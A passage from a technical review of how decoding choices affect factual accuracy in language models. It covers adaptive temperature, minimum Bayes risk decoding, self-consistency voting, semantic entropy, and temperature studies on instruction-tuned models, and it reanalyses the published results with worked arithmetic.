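They tested four newer models on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Greedy | Plain sampling | AutoDeco |
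|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B, GPQA | 51.0 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 37.9 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA | 65.9 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 59.6 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B, MMLU-Pro | 52.0 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.7 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro | 67.0 | 68.0 | 69.1 |

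AutoDeco scores between half a point below and about three points above the better of the two simple decoders in each row. Wang and colleagues report an average gain over plain sampling of 4.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four general tests, including these two, but the average gain calculated from the individual scores they list is only about 1.6 points.

The more important comparison is with the best constant temperature and p, which Wang and colleagues found by searching on the test questions themselves. A real user couldn't do this. AutoDeco scored within one point of those settings in every case. It is therefore a convenient way to avoid tuning, but there is little sign that changing the settings at every token makes answers more accurate than good constant settings do.

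The convenience may still be valuable for a system that handles many kinds of request, because the best fixed settings can differ between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, they were T = 0.8 and p = 0.9 on one mathematics test but T = 0.3 and p = 0.6 on GPQA. AutoDeco adds only 1% to 2% to the running time. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dhuliawala and colleagues ran tests on the kind of open-ended factual writing that FactualityPrompts measures.

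Newer work applies adaptive temperature to quantized models, which store their numbers with less precision to save memory and time. *ReSET* (2026) found that lowering the temperature at low-entropy tokens, where the model is nearly certain what comes next, improved these models' reasoning. An unlikely token there is usually a mistake, so removing the remaining randomness is safe. Changing the temperature at high-entropy tokens helped little.

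A rule based on one token at a time misses some of these cases. *ReSET* found that a token's entropy depends heavily on the reasoning step around it. A mathematical symbol with only one sensible value may still look uncertain because the whole step is uncertain. *ReSET* therefore argues for measuring uncertainty over the step.

*TempQuant* (2026) learns temperature and p for quantized models too, but it tunes them to match the output distribution of the original, full-precision model. If it succeeds, the quantized model should reproduce the original's behaviour, including its factual errors.

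A constant temperature is also hard to beat when a user draws several answers and needs only one of them to be right. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) calculated the best way to vary the temperature across the attempts. Varying it improved the results, but usually only modestly compared with a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts.

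## Choosing the answer that samples agree on, 2020 to 2026

A program that samples several answers to a question must choose one to return. The most probable string of tokens may not make the most probable claim, as the two-step tree in the first section showed. Suppose the model has three ways of writing the true claim that the bridge opened in 1931, each with a probability of 0.2, and one way of writing the false claim that it opened in 1932, with a probability of 0.4. Choosing the most probable string would return the false claim, even though the true claim has a total probability of 0.6.

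An exact search for the most probable text would always give the false year, although a single random sample would be right 60% of the time. To find the more probable claim, a decoder has to treat the three true sentences as the same claim, which it can do by comparing samples.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that much of the blame for the empty translations Stahlberg and Byrne had found belonged to the search for the most probable output, not to the model. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 plain samples for each test sentence. The samples covered on average 7% to 9% of the total probability for German, and less than 1% for the other two languages. When probability is spread this thinly, which translation is most probable can be almost arbitrary. Depending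 on the language pair, the empty translation appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of the test sentences, and for those sentences it made up only about one in a thousand samples.

They therefore turned to minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which older translation systems had already used. It returns the candidate with the highest expected utility:

y* = argmaxₕ (1/S) Σₛ u(yₛ, h)

Here y₁ to y_S are samples from the model, h is a candidate from the same set, and u is a utility function that measures how similar two texts are. The samples stand in for the correct answer, which isn't available during decoding. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles almost none of the other samples. The method compares every sample with every other, so 30 samples require about 900 comparisons.

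The result depends on the similarity measure u. If u is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, MBR again returns the most probable string, which has the false year. If u is 1 whenever two sentences make the same claim, each true sentence scores 0.6 and the false one 0.4, so MBR returns a true sentence.

Most real measures give partial credit. Let s be the similarity between two of the true sentences and r the similarity between a true sentence and the false one. Each true sentence then scores 0.2 + 0.4s + 0.4r, and the false one scores 0.4 + 0.6r. The true claim wins only if

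s > (1 + r)/2

"The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" differ in one word out of five, so r might be 0.8 under a measure based on shared words. The true sentences would then need a similarity to each other above 0.9, which is unlikely if their wording differs. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites a case of this weakness. MBR with COMET, the neural measure of translation quality, produced more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

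Eikema and Aziz used METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, both as the utility and to score the results. The last column shows the best of the 30 samples, which they identified using the human translation.

| Test languages | Single sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

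MBR did much better than a single sample, but its comparison with beam search is less favourable than it looks. For Nepali and Sinhala, MBR beat beam search only when translating into those languages, and beam search was slightly ahead in the other direction. When the models were trained with label smoothing, beam search reached 25.9 on the same languages, almost level with MBR. Using METEOR as both the utility and the evaluation measure also helps MBR, since Bertsch and colleagues report that MBR generally improves most on whatever measure it uses as its utility. They nevertheless conclude from later work that MBR with enough samples almost always does better than beam search.

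### Voting on the final answer

Reasoning problems often have one short answer and many ways to reach it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this in a method with three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering.
2. Sample a number of solutions, 40 in the main experiments.
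3. Extract the final answer from each one and return the most frequent answer.

The method returns the most common answer among the samples, argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer in sample i and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this is MBR with exact match on the final answer as the utility. Solutions that reach the same answer are counted together even if their reasoning differs.

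In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning steps and both reached the correct answer, 25 miles.

The table gives the percentage of questions that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered correctly. HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, and the model had to answer them from memory.

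| Test | Greedy | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA, algebra | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge and reasoning | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| HotpotQA, factual questions | 28.9 | 33.8 |

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution. This reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 59.9%, erasing nearly all of the improvement. Weighting by the average probability per token gave 74.1%, about the same as counting votes equally. A solution's total probability depends heavily on its length and wording, which don't affect a simple count of answers.

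Voting on the answer also doesn't check the reasoning behind it. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city of that name, a model produced a sampled solution that had the correct answer, no, but slightly wrong population figures.

Forty samples require about forty times as much generated text as one. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy usually levels off quickly and recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples.

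### Integrative Decoding

Exact matching doesn't work for a biography, because no two samples will be identical. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, extended the idea to long answers by combining the samples' influence at every token:

1. Sample k responses to the prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. For each response, build a new input that contains the prompt, the response, and the prompt again with an instruction to answer once more.
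3. Run the model on all k inputs in parallel and add up the log-probabilities they give to each possible next token.
4. Choose the token with the highest total, add it to all k inputs, and repeat until the answer is complete.

In symbols, with x for the prompt and rⱼ for response j, the next token is

yₜ = argmaxᵥ Σⱼ log P(v | x, rⱼ, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The method relies on models' tendency to agree with text already in their input. Suppose three of four responses date the bridge to 1931, the true year, and the fourth to 1932. Given each response as input, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to that response's year and 0.05 to the other. Multiplying the four probabilities for each year gives 0.036 for 1931 and 0.0001 for 1932. Unlike in a majority vote, however, one input can outweigh the other three. If the model assigned 1931 a probability of only 0.00001 given the fourth response, 1932 would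 win.

Cheng and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. In Biographies, the model lists five achievements of a computer scientist, and in LongFact it writes a detailed description that often exceeds a thousand tokens. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of true answers or statements.

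| Model | TruthfulQA, greedy | TruthfulQA, integrative | Biographies, greedy | Biographies, integrative | LongFact, greedy | LongFact, integrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 | 53.4 | 63.4 | 26.6 | 42.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral | 74.9 | 78.8 | 18.6 | 22.6 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 29.1 | 35.5 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 68.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 52.4 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
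| GLM-4 | 58.5 | 65.1 | 28.7 | 36.2 | 87.2 | 89.2 |

Every model improved on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the method works, but the gains range from 1.1 to 15.4 points on Biographies alone. The paper's abstract gives the best result among the six models for each benchmark. Its LongFact figure of 8.5 points is for a score that also rewards the number of true facts. The share of true statements on LongFact rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, so the main benefit there was that the answers contained more facts. GPT-4 had reference material when judging the first two benchmarks, but the published prompt for LongFact gives it only the text to judge.

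In one example, greedy decoding listed five achievements for the software engineer David Parnas, three of which were false. Integrative Decoding also listed five, and all of them counted as true, though several were quite general, such as that he advanced the theory of software architecture. Selecting for agreement probably favours general statements, because samples are more likely to share them than specific details.

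Accuracy kept rising as the number of samples grew to 16. With four samples, the method took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. Asking the model to pick the most consistent of its own responses took about 9 times as long and helped much less, partly because the model tended to choose the first response.

### What a vote amplifies

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the model gives one of them with a probability of 0.6. With five samples, that answer wins if it appears at least three times. The chance of this is

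10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

| Samples | Answer at 0.6 wins | Answer at 0.4 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If the true answer is the one with probability 0.4, a single sample is right more often than a vote. Where each claim is a single token, as with the year of the bridge, a vote over many samples gives the same result as greedy decoding but takes much more computation. Voting can do better than greedy decoding only when an answer's probability is divided among several wordings or lines of reasoning.

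Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm. He drew 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. A vote over all 64 was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because voting can lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by up to forty on one it gets right 60% of the time.

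He also tried drawing eight samples first and continuing to 64 only if fewer than three quarters of them agreed. This used about a third fewer samples and left accuracy almost unchanged, so checking agreement reduced the sampling needed but did not help avoid the harmful votes.

### Errors that samples share

More samples can't correct an error that most of them make. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. It also calculates how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

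n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes samples more likely to share an error. The study ran two sizes of Qwen3 with and without written-out reasoning, so the model stayed the same within each comparison. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On the mathematics test MATH-500, for example, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

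Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and Althoubi found no clear overall loss in the benefit of voting. None of seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence reliably beat simple counting on any of eight models.

In some tasks, samples share errors so often that voting does worse than a single answer. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4, below the 78.5 of one ordinary run, because the runs often misread a scene in the same way.

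Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

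### Disagreement as a warning sign

Samples can also help a user decide whether to trust an answer. Wang and colleagues sampled solutions to GSM8K problems from PaLM or a similar model and found that the more often the solutions agreed, the more often the answer was right. For free text, a common measure is semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. It is zero if all the samples mean the same thing. In the example with three true sentences and one false one, the entropy is 1.33 over strings but 0.67 over claims. The difference comes from rewording, which is no reason to doubt the answer.

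Comparing samples cannot reveal an error that they all share. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models on seven sets of questions, usually with ten samples at a temperature of 1. On questions where a model hallucinated, all the samples fell into one group 39% to 99% of the time, depending on the set. In some of these cases, the grouping may have wrongly put different answers together, because it relies on a similarity score. A wrong digit can change an answer completely while barely changing that score.

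For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy ranked a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 48% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measures that also used token probabilities often did better, but none was best in every case.

Temperature affects how informative disagreement between samples is. At zero, all samples are normally identical, while at a high temperature they disagree even about well-known facts. In the original bridge example, the top year has a probability of 0.40. For a well-known fact, the right year could have a probability of 0.90, with a hundred odd tokens sharing the rest.

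| Temperature | Share of top answer, known fact | Share of top answer, uncertain fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Among these settings, a temperature of 1 separates the two facts best, but the best value depends on the model's probabilities. Other decoder settings matter too. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) found that contrastive search, designed to reduce repetition, gave better uncertainty estimates on average in models trained on human preferences.

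Pawar and colleagues found that raising the temperature had opposite effects on two sets of about 200 questions each. Their detector combined disagreement with token probabilities, so the results don't isolate the effect of disagreement. On HotpotQA, the detector's ranking score rose from 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.2, as the model gave differing answers to more questions. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. For example, the accepted answers to an AmbigQA question about how many people sit on a jury in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction, so samples can disagree without any of them being wrong.

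## Temperature and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, 2023 to 2026

Much of the evidence that randomness reduces accuracy comes from base models, which have had no training as assistants. For example, when Lee and colleagues switched their three largest base models from nucleus sampling to greedy decoding, the share of unsupported names and dates fell by about 12.5 percentage points. Most people now use models further trained on instructions and human preferences. With these models, choosing T = 0 over T = 1 often changes accuracy by only a percentage point or two, and T = 0 isn't always more accurate.

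### How assistant training narrows the choice

Assistant training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, which are much more uniform in style than the web, so fewer tokens are likely at each step. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Many methods for this second stage look for the model q that maximises

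expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the model before preference training, KL is the distance measure from the section on implied objectives, and β sets how strongly the method resists change. The solution multiplies the old probability of each reply x by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If two replies start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 2, training gives the higher-reward reply 88% of their combined probability when β = 1 and 98% when β = 0.5. The reward measures what raters like, so if they like a confident false answer, training concentrates probability on it.

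Temperature has less effect when a distribution is this narrow. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, plain sampling picks the second in 40% of draws, while greedy decoding never does. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, the two methods differ in only 3% of draws.

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured this narrowing by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. Under plain sampling, the average entropy per token fell from 1.05 in the base model to 0.27 in the chat model on school mathematics, and from 2.37 to 0.52 on news text. If these figures use natural logarithms, the base model's uncertainty on news text was equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and the chat model's to choosing among fewer than 2.

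Other studies also found lower entropy after tuning. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found a mean entropy of 1.48 in a base model and 0.96 in its assistant version. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared one model's training stages on 200 questions and found that preference training cut entropy per token by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776. Reasoning models may differ. The same paper cites a finding that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made individual tokens less predictable, although the final answers became less varied.

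*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of instruction tuning and lowering the temperature. Both reduced entropy and increased log loss, so in these respects an instruction-tuned model at T = 1 behaves somewhat like a base model at a lower temperature. Instruction tuning had a larger effect in larger models.

### Fourteen decoders before and after

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the narrower distribution makes the decoder matter less. They ran 14 decoders on both versions of Llama 2, using the best settings they found for each decoder and set of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of correct answers among the 14.

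| Test | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, programming | 7.8 to 21.2 | 16.0 to 21.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 8.0 to 17.7 | 22.1 to 28.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 46.1 to 64.4 | 50.6 to 53.6 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge and reasoning | 58.1 to 63.7 | 59.1 to 60.8 |

The range is narrower for the chat model on every test, most clearly on CommonsenseQA, where greedy decoding scored 13.4 points higher than top-k sampling with the base model but 1.2 points lower with the chat model. This is good evidence about the effect of training, because both models are from the same family and are the same size.

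Shi and colleagues suggest two reasons besides higher confidence why the choice of decoder mattered less for the chat model than for the base model. The chat model repeated itself much less under greedy decoding, which removed one of that method's main faults, and its more structured writing made sampled answers more alike. On two summarisation tests, however, the choice mattered about equally for both models.

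A narrower distribution doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. With greedy decoding, the chat model answered 50.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 62.9% for the base model.

Shi and colleagues conclude that decoders without randomness tend to produce fewer false claims. They base this on FActScore, which measures the share of individual claims in a text that are correct. The chat model's three highest scores came from such decoders, with beam search highest at 47.8%. But greedy decoding, which also has no randomness, scored 44.7%, below four of the six sampling methods. DoLa, another decoder without randomness, had the lowest score, 36.4%, though its output often failed to stop properly. As in the Wikipedia study by Massarelli and colleagues, searching among several candidate texts seems to have helped more than removing randomness did.

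Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast between models of about 7 billion parameters. The models were given a relevant text and answered health questions, and a program scored how closely the facts in each answer matched those in a reference answer, from 0 to 1. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the average scores of three instruction-tuned models changed by less than 0.02 on both sets of questions. The average score of Falcon-7B, the baseline, fell from 0.604 to 0.466 on one set and from 0.454 to 0.385 on the other. Falcon also differs from the other three in its design and training data, so the comparison can't show that instruction tuning caused the difference.

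### Errors that a low temperature removes or makes permanent

Changing from T = 1 to T = 0 corrects some answers and spoils others. Let s be the share of questions that greedy decoding answers correctly. On those questions, let a be the chance that a sampled answer is also correct. On the questions that greedy decoding gets wrong, let b be the chance that a sampled answer is correct. Then

greedy accuracy − sampling accuracy = s(1 − a) − (1 − s)b

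The first term counts the sampling errors that greedy decoding removes. The second counts the correct answers that sampling would sometimes produce but greedy decoding never would, because the model ranks a false answer above them. This holds for any set of questions and any temperature.

Three invented cases show how much the result can vary:

| Case | s | a | b | Advantage of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
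| Uncertain model, mostly right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 28 points |
| Confident model, mostly right | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.4 points |
| Fairly confident model, mostly wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −4 points |

Assistant training moves a model from something like the first case towards the second. Both terms shrink, because a confident model gives nearly the same answer at T = 1 as at T = 0, whether it is right or wrong. In the third case sampling is more accurate, but it still gives a wrong answer 66% of the time.

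Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), engineers at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, argue in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that a lower temperature makes answers vary less from run to run but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. They therefore don't count it as a way to reduce hallucination. That goes a little too far, since a lower temperature does remove sampling errors. Still, a user who gets the same answer ten times at T = 0 has learned almost nothing about whether it is true.

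### Thirty-five models and invented documents

The largest of these temperature studies, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested how well models answer questions about documents in their input. It covered 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, Granite and MiniMax. It used over 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

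The test, named RIKER, starts from a database of invented people, organisations and facts. A program turns the database into documents using templates, so the correct answers are known in advance and no model could have seen them in training. There are three kinds of question:

- Single-document questions ask for a fact that one document contains.
- Aggregation questions require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents.
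- Trick questions ask about something that doesn't exist in any document, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer is a fabrication.

Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times at each. All 35 models received about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received about 128,000, and 11 received about 200,000 as well.

The model mattered far more than the temperature. With 32K tokens of input, overall accuracy at each model's best temperature ranged from 24.8% for the smallest Llama to 97.4% for GLM 4.5. The lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, but the median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the trick questions even at its best setting. Fabrication increased with longer input, and at 200K tokens every model fabricated more than 10% of the time. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32K to about 70% at 200K.

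Models that were about equally good at finding facts could differ widely in how often they invented them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at a context length of 32K tokens, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trick questions and GLM to 3.4%. Changing the temperature never closed a gap that large.

### How often zero was the best setting

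Roig counted which temperature gave the best result in 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Single-document questions | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Aggregation questions | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Overall accuracy usually varied little with temperature. At 32K, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and at 200K most gaps were below 2. A few were much larger, including 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B, both at 32K. Accuracy on aggregation questions varied more, with gaps of up to 11.9 points.

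Roig later mistakenly describes the 2 points as a median accuracy advantage for T = 0. They are the gap between the best and worst of four settings, and T = 0 wasn't the best in 40% of the combinations. Even if temperature had no effect, noise would almost always produce some gap between the four scores.

A simple count of which temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate favors T = 0, contrary to Roig's claim that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. Roig's claim rests on the three higher temperatures taken together, which gave the lowest rate in 48 of the 90 combinations (53%). T = 0 alone gave the lowest rate in the other 42. If temperature made no difference and each of the four settings were equally likely to come first, T = 0 would have done so in only 22 or 23.

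The 75% figure assumes that all four scores are equally noisy, which they probably aren't. Greedy decoding gives nearly the same answers in every run, so averaging eight runs at T = 0 removes little of the noise in its score. At higher temperatures the runs differ, so averaging removes more of it. A noisier score comes first more often, and also last more often. If the runs at T = 0 were identical, the other runs were independent and all settings were equally good, T = 0 would come first about 39% of the time, or in 35 combinations. It came first in 42 combinations for fabrication, which is only slightly more, and in 54 for overall accuracy, which is still clearly more.

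At least 18 of the 90 combinations also repeat the same model and input length on different hardware, because the 35, 26 and 11 models at the three input lengths make only 72 pairs. The counts therefore don't support the claim that higher temperatures reduce fabrication, and they are weak evidence that lower temperatures do.

In Roig's results for seven models at 32K, choosing the best temperature and hardware for each model lowered fabrication by 0 to 2.1 percentage points compared with the better of its T = 0 results. That gain is no larger than the noise in some of the measurements, since one Qwen model at T = 0 fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. For DeepSeek V3.1, fabrication rose with temperature, from 6.4% at T = 0 to 8.4% at T = 0.7 on one type of hardware.

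Roig, who created the RIKER test, works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The paper acknowledges that nobody has independently repeated the results with a different test. The study used only English documents and didn't test proprietary models such as GPT or Claude. None of this suggests a bias for or against any temperature, but documents made from templates may be easier or harder than real ones, which could affect the size of the differences.

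### Endless output at zero

Roig's evidence on endless output is much stronger than the evidence on fabrication. The study counted how often an answer reached the maximum length without finishing, and treated this as a sign that the model was stuck in a loop. At 32K, this almost never happened with most models. The table gives the percentage of unfinished answers for some of the most affected models.

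| Model and input length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.1 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200K | 13.3 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 128K | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32K | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

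In eight of the ten models that Roig lists, the loop rate fell at every step up in temperature, which is unlikely to be chance. The headline figure of 48 times more loops at T = 0 is less informative. It comes from GLM 4.7, whose loop rate at T = 1 was only 0.05%, so a few more or fewer loops would change the ratio greatly.

Roig explains the loops as Holtzman and colleagues did for GPT-2, saying that a random draw can break a loop in a way greedy decoding can't. Roig also says that longer input gives repetitive patterns more chances to form, though the study didn't test this. Reasoning models have further causes of loops, which the next section describes.

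Loops also complicate the accuracy results, because a higher temperature can raise a model's score just by letting it finish answers that would otherwise repeat endlessly. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128K, this alone could account for up to 12 points of accuracy, without any change in which facts the model ranks first.

Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. The table only partly supports 0.4, which removed about a quarter of the loops for Llama 3.1 8B and far fewer for Qwen3 4B. For short inputs, where loops are rare, there is little reason to raise the temperature above 0.

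### A test in which accuracy could only fall

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, a 2025 study of the temperature at which a model stops answering correctly, reports a much larger effect. It tested GPT-4o-mini and four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned. The models answered factual questions from memory in at most five tokens, ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and question set, and the Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

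However, for each model and each set, the researchers kept 1,000 questions that the model had already answered correctly at T = 0. That makes s equal to 1 in the formula above, so the second term disappears and sampling can't be more accurate than greedy decoding. If they had kept only questions that the model got wrong at T = 0, accuracy could only have risen.

The bridge example shows how large the effect is if we again assume that the model's probabilities match real frequencies and that it answers many similar questions.

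| Questions included | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 33% | 26% |
| Only those it gets right at T = 0 | 100% | 63% | 40% |
| Only those it gets wrong at T = 0 | 0% | 13% | 16% |

The model and the decoder are the same in all three rows. Sampling at T = 1 lowers accuracy by 14 points on the full set of questions and by 60 points on the preselected ones.

The selection was deliberate and suits the study's purpose, which was to find out how firmly a model has stored the facts it knows. Raising the temperature reduced accuracy less for answers that were numbers or places than for names of people. The paper suggests that this is because a number takes fewer tokens than a name. If each token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer comes out right 90% of the time and a four-token name only 66%.

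But users can't learn from the study how much overall accuracy would change with temperature. The study presents its findings as contradicting a 2024 result by Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven, who, by its account, found that temperatures between 0 and 1.6 had no significant effect on problem solving. The two results may well be compatible, since the study concerns facts that the model already gets right, while Renze and Guven tested problem solving.

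### A newer test with no clear difference

Pan, Lu and colleagues ran a more balanced comparison in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026). They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer from memory and give every version they knew. Another model graded each answer as complete if it gave all the verified versions, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong one.

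The table compares T = 0 with T = 1 for four models, with everything else kept the same. The values are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3 | 11.8 | 30.4 | 29.5 |

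The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The questions were not selected based on whether these models could answer them at T = 0, so accuracy could have risen or fallen.

Complete recall is a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy, though. A model that gives one correct date and omits the other gets no credit for completeness, though many users would accept its answer. The share of failed answers is closer to an ordinary error rate. At T = 0, it was up to 1.4 points lower for three models and 0.9 points higher for the fourth. Pan and colleagues report a significance test only for complete answers. The results are consistent with a true difference of one or two points in the failure rate, or with no difference.

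The task may also reduce the effect of temperature, because a model that knows both dates can mention them in either order. If the question allowed only one date, the first random draw would determine which one the model gave.

A smaller study of a rewriting task found slightly fewer errors at higher temperatures. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to adapt 25 invented résumés to job advertisements. Programs then counted false additions, such as software that didn't exist at the time of the job. Without any safeguards, the résumés averaged 2.48 errors at T = 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.0. These results don't establish a trend, because the sample was small and the first figure has a margin of error of ±1.5.

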